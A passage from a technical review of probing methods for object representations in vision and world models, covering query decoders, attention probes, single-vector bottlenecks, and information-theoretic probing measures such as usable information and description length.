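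The test used pairs of images, in which the second was a copy of the first except that the target had swapped its colour, its shape or both with other objects. This changed the correct answer but not the total number of objects of each colour and of each shape. A probe had to get both images right, so one that relied only on these totals would give the same answer to both and fail. Random guessing succeeds on one pair in 36, or 2.8 per cent.

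The table gives the percentage accuracy on pairs for this task and two others from the same study. All the probes use a small nonlinear output head.

| How the probe collects the activations | Colour and shape | Shape only | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP's own summary vector | 3.2 | 53.6 | 3.8 |
| Plain average | 3.5 | 58.9 | 4.3 |
| One query | 93.5 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| True target region | 99.3 | 97.9 | 33.0 |
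| Random guessing | 2.8 | 25.0 | 1.0 |

On single images, the probe on the plain average looked much better. It was right 65.7 per cent of the time with 10 to 19 other objects and 44.8 per cent with 40 or more, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. But its accuracy rose by 28.4 points as the number of distractors with the target's shape increased from one to three, and fell by 24.9 points as the number with the other target shape increased from one to three. This suggests that the probe was estimating which colours and shapes were common in the image. The query's accuracy stayed between 97 and 99 per cent throughout.

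Michalkiewicz and colleagues also compared how much each readout changed in response to irrelevant and relevant changes in the image. They took the variance caused by replacing the other objects and divided it by the squared change caused by editing the target. As the images became more crowded, this ratio rose from 7.0 to 15.4 for the plain average but stayed near 0.3 for the query.

With the target alone on the canvas, all four SigLIP probes in this task were at least 99.6 per cent accurate. Averaging shrinks the target's signal just as much in those images as in crowded ones, so it fails in crowded images mainly because of the other objects. This explanation fits CLIP, a similar model, less well. With the target alone, probes on CLIP's plain average were only 46 to 53 per cent accurate, perhaps because they had trained only on crowded images.

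#### What the query had to work out

The appendix repeats the main task with linear output heads. On SigLIP, the plain average scored 2.8 per cent, the query 94.1 and the true target region 99.3. The query scored 99.1 per cent on CLIP and 97.5 on SigLIP 2. The high scores therefore didn't depend on a nonlinear head. Apart from the normalisation, the linear version consists of one where-probe and a what-probe for each of the six answers.

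A simple where-probe could solve this task by adding, for example, 5 for any target colour and 5 for any target shape. The target would then score 10 and every other object at most 5. If each object covers four patches and 30 of the others score 5, the target still gets about 83 per cent of the attention. These numbers are illustrative, not measured from the trained query. Such a probe needs colour and shape at the same position, but doesn't need information about which positions form an object.

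The targets were also small enough for one position to cover much of the object. The main text gives the target's size as 14 pixels, the width of one patch. The appendix gives about 14 pixels from the centre to the edge, which would make the target 28 pixels, or two patches, across. In either case, a patch inside the target receives the target's colour and a large part of its outline directly from the image. The encoder's attention layers can add the rest from neighbouring patches.

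The result is therefore good evidence that SigLIP's patch vectors encode a small object's colour and shape together, but it does not show that SigLIP groups the patches of a larger object. Michalkiewicz and colleagues did not run a harder test with targets several patches wide, with the colour at one end and the identifying shape at the other.

They also report no results for an untrained encoder or raw image patches, so the experiment doesn't measure how much SigLIP contributed to the probe's results. Colour alone would probably be easy to read from raw pixels. Recognising an upright triangle wherever it falls on the patch grid should be harder for a linear probe, but measuring how much harder would require one of these baselines.

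The shape-only task partly addresses this concern. Every object is black, and the query must identify whether the target is a circle or an upright triangle. The targets are about half as large as before, and the other objects range from the target's size to 11.5 times as large. These include inverted and sideways triangles, so finding just any triangle isn't enough. The query reached 93.7 per cent, close to the 97.9 per cent for the true target region, so colour was not essential. However, according to the appendix, these targets are about 16 pixels across, close to the width of a single patch, so this task tests grouping even less than the first.

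#### Natural images

The third task used photographs with two objects of the same category but different colours, such as a brown animal above a white one. For each object, the probe had to answer a question such as "What color is the above animal?" with one of ten colours, and a pair counted as correct only if both answers were right. SigLIP's text encoder turned each question into a vector, and a learned linear map turned that vector into the query.

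Given only the question, the probe reached 2.3 per cent accuracy, and adding a plain average of the image raised this only to 4.3 per cent. The average was the same for both questions, so the probe could not pick out a different animal for each. The query reached 17.0 per cent. Its attention was concentrated on the equivalent of about five patches, with an average of 62 per cent on a single patch.

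The query may have found the right animal by adding a score for "animal" to a score for "high up", as described earlier. As with any prompted query, the question reveals that the object exists, so the experiment tests whether the query can select an object, not whether it can discover all the objects in a scene.

The 33.0 per cent for the true target region is hard to interpret as an upper bound. According to the main text, the probe averaged the existing patch vectors inside the object's box, but according to the appendix, the object was cut out and enlarged to fill the whole image, which would let SigLIP process it again in more detail. If the appendix is right, part of the gap between 17.0 and 33.0 per cent would come from this added detail. Mislabelled colours and inaccurate boxes in the dataset also limit any probe's score.

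### When attention adds little

Results on video models are more mixed. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, trained three kinds of probe to distinguish physically possible from impossible videos. The linear probe and the small nonlinear network (MLP) each received the average of all the activation vectors. The attention probe received the vectors separately, passed information between them in a self-attention layer and then read them with cross-attention.

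The two benchmarks are Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) and IntPhys2. On MVP, a probe must classify both videos in a similar-looking pair correctly, and guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. On IntPhys2, it must rank both physically possible videos of a scene above both impossible ones, which a random ranking does one time in six (about 17 per cent). The table gives each probe's accuracy in per cent at its best layer, for three of the six models.

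| Model and benchmark | Linear | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, MVP | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| VideoMAE, MVP | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| LTX-Video, MVP | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |
| V-JEPA, IntPhys2 | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 |
| VideoMAE, IntPhys2 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 |
| LTX-Video, IntPhys2 | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 |

On MVP, the attention probe beat the linear probe by 47.5 points for V-JEPA. The MLP achieved 40.2 of those points from the average alone, so most of the information survived averaging but needed a nonlinear readout. For VideoMAE, the MLP achieved only about half of the gain. Separate positions may have mattered more there, but the attention probe also had an extra layer to process them.

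On IntPhys2, the attention probe for LTX-Video, a video generator, scored 1.3 points lower than the linear probe. The test set has only 51 scenes, so this difference is smaller than the value of a single scene.

Punzo and colleagues also shuffled the frames of the test videos. For V-JEPA 2.1 on IntPhys2, in the one training run they tested this way, the linear probe scored 35.3 per cent and the attention probe 60.8 per cent. Shuffling changed neither score, so the attention probe's advantage here apparently did not depend on frame order. It could have come from access to separate positions or simply from greater capacity. The study did not test a single query with a linear head, which would help to decide between these explanations.

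Tristram and colleagues' comparison is more informative here because their simple probe already scores each position separately. They trained this probe and an attention probe with about 4.3 million parameters on the same final-layer activations, computed from videos of a person opening drawers and doors with a force-sensing gripper. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured force within each contact, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation.

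| Model | Linear score, then maximum | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.368 | 0.443 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 0.313 | 0.259 |
| VGGT-Omega | 0.215 | 0.149 |
| DINOv3 | 0.108 | 0.170 |

The larger probe improved results on two models and worsened them on the other two. On DINOv3, it tracked changes in force better but predicted the amount of force much less accurately, with R² falling from −0.06 to −0.63. The training set had only 724 video segments, many overlapping, so overfitting is a plausible reason for the worse results. Tristram and colleagues chose the attention probe's design using V-JEPA and kept it unchanged for the other models, which may have favoured V-JEPA.

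Attention should also add little when the model has already copied the relevant information to most positions, because $M$ in the dilution formula is then close to $N$ and averaging loses almost nothing. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*. In the video encoders they studied, the direction of a ball's motion became readable about a third of the way through the network, and after that many patches carried the same information about it. When they tested V-JEPA 2 on possible and impossible videos, a linear probe on the average and a probe that kept the patches separate both improved sharply at about that depth, from near 50 per cent to roughly 85 to 95 per cent.

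When many positions carry the same information, however, a per-position map no longer shows which object the information describes. If there is one ball, a patch of empty background that encodes "moving left" can only be describing that ball. If there are two balls moving in opposite directions, the background might encode both "left" and "right", and attending to a different background patch would not show which ball is moving which way. The activations would have to link each direction to its ball some other way, for instance by storing it with the ball's colour or location.

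## Activations that have no positions to attend to

A query picks out an object by giving some positions more weight than others. When a model compresses the whole scene into one vector, as LeWorldModel does for each video frame, there is only one position to weight. A query decoder attached to that vector may still output the right list of objects, but it can't use attention to separate them.

### Attention over a single token

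With $N = 1$, the sum in the softmax formula has a single term, which is also the numerator:

$$\alpha_{i1} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_1/\sqrt{d})}{\exp(q_i \cdot k_1/\sqrt{d})} = 1$$

The weight is 1 regardless of the query vector, the query matrix, the key matrix or any position code in the key, so every query receives the same value vector, $W_V x$. Extra attention heads don't help, because each also gives the token a weight of 1. The combined output of the heads is a linear map of the scene vector, written $Ax$ below.

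Given such a vector, DETR's own decoder would output the same object for every query. It could list the red ball many times, but never both the red ball and the blue ball. Its working vectors start at zero, and the learned vectors $e_i$ affect only the attention scores. Since the scores no longer matter, all the working vectors are identical after the first layer. Self-attention can't make them differ later, because any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector.

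The remedy is to start each working vector at $e_i$ instead of zero. After the first cross-attention step,

$$h_i = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(e_i + Ax)$$

The queries now differ, but only by a constant. Suppose a linear layer predicted an object's column from $e_i + Ax$, without LayerNorm. Its output would be $w \cdot Ax + w \cdot e_i$. Only the second term depends on the query, and it is the same for every image. So if the predictions from two queries were two columns apart in one image, they would be two columns apart in every image.

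The decoder therefore needs nonlinear layers to separate objects. Suppose the scene vector stores one ball's column in the number $a$ and another ball's column in the number $b$, both between 1 and 8. One hidden unit computes $\max(0, a + g_i)$ and another computes $\max(0, b + g'_i)$, where $g_i$ and $g'_i$ come from the learned vector $e_i$. For query 1, $g_1 = 0$ and $g'_1 = -10$, so the second unit is always zero and the sum of the two units is $a$. For query 2 the values are reversed and the sum is $b$. The learned vectors work as switches inside an ordinary network, and the whole decoder has the form

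$$\hat{y}_i = f(x, e_i)$$

The formulas imply that each output also depends on the other queries' learned vectors if the decoder has self-attention, but those vectors are the same for every image.

In the example, the model had already stored the two balls in separate numbers, so the decoder only had to select one. But with enough hidden units, the same kind of network could compute the balls from a re-coded picture. With 64 positions, a researcher can at least inspect the attention weights to see what each query read, but here every weight is 1, so the weights don't provide that information.

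### Slots compared with one vector

Attention contributes nothing here, so a researcher can drop it and train an ordinary network to output all the objects at once. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) did this in the main comparison of slots with single vectors. They trained 250 models of six designs without labels. Four designs use slots (MONet, GENESIS, Slot Attention and SPACE), and the other two are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into one vector and reconstruct the image from it.

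The models were trained on five sets of synthetic images, four of which have labels for the objects' properties. In the version used, each CLEVR image has up to six solid shapes. Each Multi-dSprites image has two to five flat shapes, each Tetrominoes image has three Tetris-like pieces, and each Shapestacks image has a tower of blocks. The VAE's vector had 64 numbers for each slot a slot model would normally get, or 448 on CLEVR.

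Dittadi and colleagues then froze the models, trained predictors on 10,000 images and tested them on 2,000 more. The predictors were either linear or had one, two or three hidden layers of 256 units. For a slot model, the same predictor is applied to each slot separately and outputs one object per slot. A VAE's predictor takes the whole vector and outputs a list of objects. With seven slots of 64 numbers, the VAE's linear predictor therefore has 49 times as many weights as the slot model's.

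Despite this advantage, VAEs generally scored lower. The benefit of a larger predictor depended on the property. On CLEVR, a linear predictor read colour and size from the VAE's vector fairly well, and larger predictors did no better. For piece shape on Tetrominoes and colour on Shapestacks, a linear predictor was no better than an uninformed guess, but predictors with one or two hidden layers reached relatively high accuracy. For many other properties, larger predictors didn't help much. Dittadi and colleagues conclude that the vectors contain much of the information in a less accessible form.

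Probe results are ambiguous for the properties that needed hidden layers. The VAE may have stored Shapestacks colours in a nonlinear code that the predictor decoded, or the predictor may have computed which colour belonged to which block. The need for a nonlinear predictor doesn't settle this, because some slots needed one too. On Tetrominoes, a linear predictor identified piece shapes perfectly from Slot Attention, but the other three slot designs needed larger predictors.

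### Scoring without looking at the image

The VAE's predictor outputs a list, so its outputs have to be paired with the true objects. Dittadi and colleagues tried two methods. One is Hungarian matching with the prediction error as the cost. The other sorts the true objects by their properties in a fixed order, using the second property to break ties in the first, and then compares output 1 with the first object, output 2 with the second, and so on.

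Sorting gives away part of the answer. Suppose two balls appear at random columns, measured from 0 to 1, and the list always starts with the leftmost. On average, the first ball is at 1/3 and the second at 2/3. A predictor that outputs 1/3 and 2/3 for every image has an R² of 0.33, although it has used nothing from the image. For $n$ objects placed independently and uniformly at random, the best constant list scores

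$$R^2 = \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The formula gives 0.5 for three objects and 0.71 for six, and follows from the average positions of sorted random numbers. The effect is mostly limited to properties that come early in the sorting order. For example, if column determines the order and is unrelated to colour, a ball's colour can't be predicted from its place in the list.

Hungarian matching does not remove this problem. If each object has only a column and matching minimizes squared error, it always pairs the smaller prediction with the smaller true value, so the constant list scores 0.33 again. Dittadi and colleagues note that matching can find a suitable object for most guesses in a constant set if the guesses are varied. In a few cases, matching helped an uninformed predictor more than sorting did.

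They correct for this by comparing every score with the best score a constant output can achieve. One predictor handles all slots, so its best constant output is the mean of each numerical property and the most common category of each categorical property. For VAEs, they trained a constant list by gradient descent and repeated this ten times because the result depends on the random starting values. The baselines were high for several properties that the VAEs had seemed to encode well, including horizontal and vertical location on CLEVR, Multi-dSprites and Tetrominoes.

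A query decoder needs the second kind of baseline even when it reads many positions, because each query has its own learned vector and can learn its own constant guess. With six objects, a constant list of guesses could already score a location R² of 0.71, so a decoder that scores 0.75 might be only slightly better.

### Foundation models in the comparison

Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, extended the comparison to 15 kinds of representation, including DINOv2 and other foundation models trained on large general image collections. They repeated the property test with Hungarian matching and one hidden layer. For DINOv2, they treated each of the 256 patch vectors as a slot.

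This test is lenient on DINOv2. On CLEVR, the matching can use the best six of 256 predictions, and the other 250 incur no penalty because the predictor has no "no object" class. A good score would show that some patch encodes each object's properties, but not that a probe could produce a list of the right length.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues used property prediction mainly as a check on a harder test, in which a transformer answered questions about the image from the frozen vectors. A typical question asks for the shape of the object to the right of the green cube. Models with better scores on most properties also tended to answer more questions correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a 15-layer transformer. CLEVRTex is a version of CLEVR with textured objects and backgrounds.

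| Representation | Vectors per image | CLEVR | CLEVRTex | Multi-dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 54.5 | 51.9 | 76.8 |
| Slot Attention | 6 to 11 | 92.5 | 55.3 | 95.4 |
| DINOv2 | 256 | 98.9 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

The strong results for DINOv2 show that a model's activations can be used to answer questions about objects even if the model has no slots. But DINOv2 has positions, so these results are not evidence that a single vector is enough. Having slots was not sufficient for good results, since Slot Attention was barely better than the VAE on textured scenes.

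Too little transformer training doesn't seem to explain the VAE's poor results. On Multi-dSprites, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues paired the VAE with a 20-layer transformer trained on 320,000 images for 3 million steps. It still did worse than Slot Attention or DINOv2 with a two-layer transformer trained on 40,000 images for 600,000 steps. The VAE also had far more parameters than Slot Attention (19.2 million against 0.9 million on CLEVR).

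Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues cut the VAE's vector into pieces of 64 numbers and gave each piece to the transformer as a token, which worked better than using the whole vector as one token. Cutting the vector gives attention several tokens to weight, but nothing in the VAE's training makes a piece correspond to an object. The pieces may also have worked better simply because a linear layer mapped each token to 126 numbers, so a single token of 448 numbers would have lost information before the transformer could use it.

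All these single-vector results come from VAEs, which learn to reconstruct images. A world model learns to predict what happens next, so its vector could encode the same scene differently.

### World models with one vector per frame

LeWorldModel has an encoder of about 5 million parameters and a predictor network, which predicts the next frame's vector from the vectors of recent frames and an action. The training loss combines the squared error of the prediction with a term that pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. This second term stops the encoder from mapping every frame to the same vector.

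Neither term of the loss favours storing each object in its own slot-like block of numbers. Applying the same rotation to every frame's vector and adjusting the predictor to match would leave the Gaussian and the size of the prediction errors unchanged, but numbers that had each described one object would now describe a mixture of several. A linear probe could undo the rotation, so mixing alone doesn't make the objects unreadable.

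The encoder computes patch vectors alongside its summary token, and a researcher could attach a query decoder to those, but only for frames the encoder has processed. The predictor outputs a single vector, so a predicted future frame has no patch vectors to read.

Maes and colleagues also trained probes to predict physical quantities from the single vector, and report that it encodes meaningful physical structure. In their test environments, this is easier than listing objects. Push-T has one agent pushing one block, and OGBench-Cube has a robot arm and a cube. "The location of the block" always refers to the same thing, as with the single ball in Breakout, so the probes' success doesn't test whether a list of objects can be decoded from the vector.

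### Pictures decoded from one vector

Researchers often illustrate what a single vector contains by training a decoder to turn it back into an image. The world model H-JEPA uses learned queries for this. Such a decoder can have one query for each patch of the output, so an image of 8 by 8 patches would need 64 queries. By the argument above, all 64 receive the same scene vector, and the network uses each query's learned vector to determine which patch to generate.

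In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a high-level planner to a frozen LeWorldModel to propose intermediate target vectors for the original planner to reach. They also trained a small transformer to decode the model's vectors into images. On Push-T, with goals 50 steps away, the proposed targets decoded into diffuse images with no clear location for the objects. Restricting the high-level planner to sequences close to those in the training data made the images sharper.

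Success rates support Caselli and colleagues' reading that the diffuse targets were poor. The original planner reached the goal in 73.3 per cent of attempts with vectors of real future frames as targets, and in 38.7 per cent with the unrestricted high-level planner. Restricting the high-level planner raised the success rate to 48.7 per cent. The researchers used the decoder only for analysis. Its pictures help to identify where planning went wrong, but the blur would be hard to interpret without the success rates, because a decoder can also produce a diffuse image when a vector is unlike any it was trained on.

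A sharp image would not show that the model stores the objects separately, because the decoder only has to output the right colours for each patch. It can colour the four patches of the red ball correctly without identifying them as parts of one object, since the person looking at the picture groups them.

For example, a vector could contain a thumbnail made of the average colour of each patch in an 8 by 8 grid. This takes 192 numbers, three per patch, which is also the length of a token in LeWorldModel's encoder. If an invertible linear map mixed these numbers, a linear decoder would still recover the thumbnail exactly, and a person might recognise the cube and the balls in it. But the vector would contain no more information about which patches form an object than the thumbnail's pixels do.

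The picture has the right colours in the right places, which the decoder could not achieve from a tally of "two red things, one blue thing", so the vector must link colour to location. Finer details in the picture are weaker evidence of what the vector contains, because the decoder may supply them itself. If every training image contains the same block, the decoder can learn the block's outline and needs only its location and angle from the vector.

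With Dittadi and colleagues' VAEs, the quality of the reconstructed images could differ greatly from the quality of the object lists predicted from their vectors. On CLEVR scenes with more objects than in training, the reconstructions contained the correct number of objects, although some had the wrong size, colour or shape. But on ordinary scenes, predictors trained on the VAEs' vectors often did little better than giving the same list for every scene. Among the slot models, segmentation quality generally predicted property scores better than image reconstruction accuracy did.

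A more direct test of separate storage is to change one object and check whether the others are still readable. Dittadi and colleagues gave one object an unfamiliar colour, texture or shape. For the slot models, predictions about the unchanged objects stayed largely the same, as expected if objects are stored separately. The VAEs showed a similar trend, but their scores were often too close to the constant baseline to support a conclusion.

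## Reading a scene versus computing it

When a query decoder succeeds, it is tempting to conclude something about the model it reads. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. The decoder recovers each object's attributes on new scenes.
2. The decoder learns about a new scene only from the activations, so the activations contained what it recovered.
3. The model therefore represents the objects.

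Steps 1 and 2 can be sound. The learned queries are the same for every image, so a decoder that lists the right objects in thousands of unfamiliar scenes must get that information from the activations. But both steps also hold for an object detector that reads raw pixels. If step 3 followed from them, every image file would represent its objects one by one, and saying that a model does so would mean very little.

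### Why the information alone is not enough

Let $X$ be the image, $Z$ the activations and $Y$ the list of objects. The mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is the number of bits by which $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$, for a reader with unlimited computing power. The model computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, so

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

By the data-processing inequality, processing can lose information about the objects but cannot add any. For a world model, $X$ has to include every frame and action the model has processed, because a ball that has rolled behind a post appears in earlier frames but not in the current one.

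*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information to define how well a model links features to objects. Its "binding information" is $I(O;Z)$, where $O$ records which combinations of features are present in the scene. A variant subtracts the information that follows from the features alone. In the three-object scene, for example, the features present are red, blue, cube and ball. Seven sets of objects would produce those four features, such as a red cube with a blue ball, or a blue cube with a red ball. If all seven are equally likely, identifying the right one takes $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits.

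Huang and colleagues report that the patch tokens of vision transformers contain nearly all of the binding information, while the summary token contains less than half. A simplified attention probe can decode the information in the patch tokens. Their definition of binding information assumes that an ideal observer could determine the objects from the image, so the image itself always scores 100 per cent. The near-perfect result for patch tokens therefore shows that the models kept the information, but it doesn't show that they organised it.

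### Three inputs for the same decoder

To see the gap in the argument more easily, suppose we give one query decoder, with plenty of capacity and training data, three different inputs for the scene with the red cube, the blue ball and the red ball.

If the decoder gets raw image patches, it has to recognise shapes, work out which patches belong together and list the results. Object detectors do all of this, so a large enough decoder can too. Its attention maps might even line up with the three objects, although the input is only a picture.

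Now suppose a model stores each object's attributes at the positions the object covers, but we scramble its activations before the decoder gets them. We join the 64 vectors into one long vector, multiply it by a fixed invertible matrix and cut the result into 64 new vectors. Each new vector mixes information from the whole image. No information is lost, because the inverse matrix restores the original, but an attention head applies the same value matrix at every position and in general can't undo the mixing. The decoder would need much more computation than before to produce the same list.

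If the model's next layer first multiplies by the inverse matrix, the scrambling changes none of the later activations or outputs, and the model can use the objects as easily as before. A small decoder's failure would then reflect a mismatch between the decoder and the scrambled activations, not a failure of the model to represent the objects.

Finally, suppose the model has written a finished list of objects into one token: red cube at row 2.5, column 2.5; blue ball at 2.5, 6.5; red ball at 6.5, 4.5. This token represents objects if any activations do, but every query would attend to it, so the attention maps would look less object-like than those on raw patches. The decoder would also need a nonlinear layer to select a different entry for each query, as it does with any single vector.

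| Input | Contains the list? | Work left for the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Raw patches | Yes | Recognising shapes, grouping patches, listing objects |
| Scrambled activations | Yes | Undoing the scrambling, grouping positions, listing objects |
| Finished list in one token | Yes | Selecting one entry per query |

The decoder could score 100 per cent on all three inputs, but it would have to do a different amount of computation for each, and accuracy alone doesn't measure that difference.

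### The case for the best available probe

Some researchers reject the distinction between reading and computing. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing is simply a way to estimate mutual information, and that researchers should therefore use the most accurate probe they can train. A probe $q$ predicts $Y$ from $Z$ with an average error, in bits, of

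$$H_q(Y\mid Z) = H(Y\mid Z) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

$H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains for a perfect reader, and the KL term, which is never negative, is the extra error from an imperfect probe. Subtracting the probe's error from the initial uncertainty $H(Y)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe has a smaller KL term and gives a tighter bound, so on this view a deliberately weak probe only makes the estimate worse.

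Pimentel and colleagues also conclude from this position that measuring the amount of grammatical information in the vectors of BERT, a language model, would reveal nothing about BERT. The model almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. In principle, a reader could recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does.

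The same reasoning applies to images. An encoder with perfect numerical precision would almost certainly give every digital image a different summary vector, which would identify the image and therefore its objects. Huang and colleagues' result for the summary token is, strictly speaking, a lower bound on the binding information it contains. Their probes could extract less than half of that information, but the rest may still have been present.

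To get a more useful measure, Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information BERT adds to fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. For predicting parts of speech, the estimate was positive in only five of eleven languages. In English, BERT added an estimated 0.16 bits of information about a label with 3.61 bits of uncertainty. In Basque, the estimate was −0.06 bits. The true value can't be negative, because BERT's vector identifies the word and therefore its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to limited training data, so even their best probes partly measured how easy the information was to learn. They recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

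The best-probe rule is still right for finding out what a model has discarded. To test whether LeWorldModel's single vector still contains the third ball, a researcher should use the strongest decoder available, because a weak one could fail even if the ball is there. The same decoder is a poor test of whether the model has already separated the balls, because a decoder that succeeds may have separated them itself.

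### Usable information

One way to repair the argument is to limit the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes or all one-layer query decoders:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[z](y)\big]$$

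Here $f[z](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the true answer $y$ when given the activations $z$. The second formula gives the lowest average error that any predictor in the family can achieve. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same quantity for predictors that receive no activations.

As an invented example, suppose the question is whether the left-hand ball is red or blue, with equal odds. Without the activations, the error is 1 bit. If the best one-layer decoder always gives the correct colour a probability of 0.9, its error is 0.15 bits, so the activations provide 0.85 bits of usable information. If the best such decoder on raw patches always gives the correct colour only 0.6, the patches provide 0.26 bits, and the model has added 0.59 bits.

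Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But for ordinary language-processing programs, the message has almost no usable information about those plans until it is decrypted. The scrambled activations are a milder case. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

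Xu and colleagues show that for linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information equals R² multiplied by the total variance of the target. The difference in Zhang's Breakout probe scores between raw pixels and IRIS's activations is therefore a difference in how much information linear predictors can use. The true amount of usable information can't be negative, because the definition requires every family of predictors to include some that ignore the input. Zhang's negative scores mean that the fitted probes did worse than a constant guess on the test data.

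To measure usable information with a query decoder, $f[z](y)$ must be the probability of the whole list of objects in any order. If all the objects are different, this is the sum of the probabilities of every way to pair them with queries. The matching loss uses only one pairing, and DETR's box-overlap term and reduced weight for "no object" don't correspond to bits. A researcher can still train the decoder with this loss but would have to score it using the probability of the whole list.

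*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "observer-relative" and says the framework's main strength is that it puts very different comparisons on one scale. The paper also describes a version for single examples, which can be negative when a predictor would have done better without the input. For a query decoder, these scores could show whether the activations help only in simple scenes or also in harder ones, such as when two red balls touch.

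The weakness is that the researcher has to choose $\mathcal V$, and the choice can determine the result. If $\mathcal V$ includes large detectors, raw patches may provide nearly as much usable information as the activations. If it includes only linear probes at each position, none of them can group positions into objects. Usable information is also harder to estimate for large families. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error by a term that grows with the family's complexity and another that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving the second term takes four times as many scenes.

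### Description length

Another solution is to keep the decoder large but penalize it for what it has to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the correct labels, which she has to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because she only has to send what it fails to predict. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also include the bits he needs to obtain it.

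In the online version, Alice sends the first block of $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses it to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. After $S$ blocks, the total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

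where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short message.

Suppose there are 1,000 scenes, each with a two-way question, and the first block contains 100. The answers in that block take 1 bit each. A decoder trained on a finished object list might need 0.2 bits for each of the remaining 900 answers, for a total of 100 + 180 = 280 bits. A decoder trained on raw patches might need 0.9 bits for each, for a total of 100 + 810 = 910 bits. The message lengths would differ even if both decoders became equally accurate after training on all 1,000 scenes.

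The variational version charges for the probe directly:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid z_i)$$

The distribution $\alpha$ describes the probe's weights before training, and $\beta$ describes them afterwards. The first term is large if the weights have to be specified precisely, and the second is the code length of the labels given the probe.

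Voita and Titov tested both versions on ELMo, an earlier language model. At its lowest layer, a probe predicted real parts of speech with 93.7 per cent accuracy and random labels attached to each word with 96.3 per cent, which would suggest that the layer encoded the random labels better. The variational codes suggested the opposite, since the code for the real labels was shorter, at 163 kilobits compared with 267 for the random ones. The training method also removed unneeded units from the probe's two hidden layers, leaving 33 and 49 of the original 1,000 per layer for the real labels, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

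They also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the lowest layer. At the next layer up, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. This is the best argument for description length, because it reveals a large difference that barely shows in accuracy. Description length also gave stable results across probe designs. For the lowest layer, accuracy was higher on the random labels than on the real ones in eight of ten designs, but the code was never shorter for the random labels.

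The method is still used for language models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both the variational and online codes. The online code is probably the safer choice for query decoders. Voita and Titov note that earlier work on images found the variational code much less efficient, although the two codes agreed in their own experiments. The online code also works with an ordinary decoder, but Voita and Titov's schedule would require training the decoder ten times, on increasingly large parts of the dataset.

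Description length also has weaknesses. It measures how much the decoder has to learn, but not what it has to learn. With plain coloured shapes, even raw patches might give a short code because the task is easy. The code length also includes learning to divide objects among the queries, which the decoder has to do for most inputs. A decoder already trained on object detection would start with much of the required knowledge, and the code length would leave that knowledge out. A fair comparison therefore has to train the same decoder from random weights for each input.

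### A probe built like the model

The scrambled activations raise a different problem, because the model's next layer may be able to undo the scrambling. If it can, the relevant measure is what that layer can extract, not what a decoder chosen by the researcher can. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same architecture as a component of the model. Such a probe measures how much information that component could extract from the activations it receives. In terms of usable information, $\mathcal V$ is the set of functions the component can compute as its weights vary.

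They tested this on grammar in BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. A transformer combines words only in its attention heads, so their probe is a single attention head with newly trained key and query matrices. A sentence's syntax tree is a set of links between words, and the probe computes the probability of a tree $a$ from its attention weights $w_{ij}$:

$$q(a\mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'}\prod_{(i,j)\in a'} w_{ij}}$$

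Here $r$ stands for the activations. The numerator is the product of the weights on the tree's links, and the denominator is the sum of these products over all possible trees.

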